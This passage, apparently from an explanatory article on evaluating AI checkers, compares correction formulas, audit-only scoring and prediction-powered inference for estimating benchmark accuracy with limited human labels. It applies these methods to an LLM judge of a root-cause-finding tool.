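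With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.88 + 0.02 = 0.90. This is the same as adding *e* to the score and subtracting twice the share of items on which the checker repeats a wrong label, so it takes the shared errors into account. With λ = 0, only the audited items count. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the cheap labels are biased, and a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as using human labels alone. If the benchmark has 10,000 items, the best weight in this example is about 0.5:

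| Method | Estimate | 95% margin or range | Needs independent errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 0.95 | 0.92 to 1 | Yes |
| Audited items only | 0.88 | ± 4.5 points | No |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.90 | ± 4.4 points | No |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.5 | 0.89 | ± 3.6 points | No |

The last method is about as precise as rescoring 300 audited items, so the original labels save the team roughly 100 human judgments. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the cheap labels are no more accurate than the system being tested, no unbiased method using them can cut the number of human labels by more than half. The proof assumes random sampling and yes-or-no scores, and it also covers labels from poorly instructed crowdworkers. Evaluating a checker that is better than its benchmark's labels therefore still requires a reasonably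 large audit.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for choosing the number of human labels in advance. If the model-generated labels are uninformative, the required number is the same as in a study that uses only human labels. Treating the model-generated labels as true to save effort is unsafe. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, doing so produced an interval that missed the true value.

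Prediction-powered inference and rescoring both depend on the audited items being a fair sample. Lee and colleagues show that both can be biased if the system under test is more or less accurate on the audited items than on the rest. They also show that their own correction remains valid as long as the scorer's error rates are the same on both sets of items. This is not much of a concern if a team has drawn its 200 items at random from the benchmark. The team can also reuse the human answers for every checker that gives yes-or-no verdicts on those items.

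None of these methods handles items with more than one reasonable label. Guerdan and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference treats a single human rating as the truth for each item. The auditors should therefore be able to mark an item as indeterminate, and the team can report the score twice, once counting those items as correct and once counting them as errors. If ten of the 200 items are indeterminate, the two scores will differ by five points.

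Prediction-powered inference saves more work when the automatic labels are very accurate. CREED's judge is probably very accurate, because it sees the fix and so has a much easier task than CREED. Liu and Böhme could have run CREED and the judge on the other 843 functions in their pool and used the 50 confirmed functions to correct the result. If the judge's two known errors among CREED's misses are typical, this would reduce the margin of error on recall from about 11 points to about 6. The extra CREED runs would cost at most about $110 at Anthropic's current prices. The main difficulty is that about a sixth of the extra functions probably don't contain the root cause, so a model would have to screen them. The 60 functions already read by hand could be used to estimate how often the model screens incorrectly.
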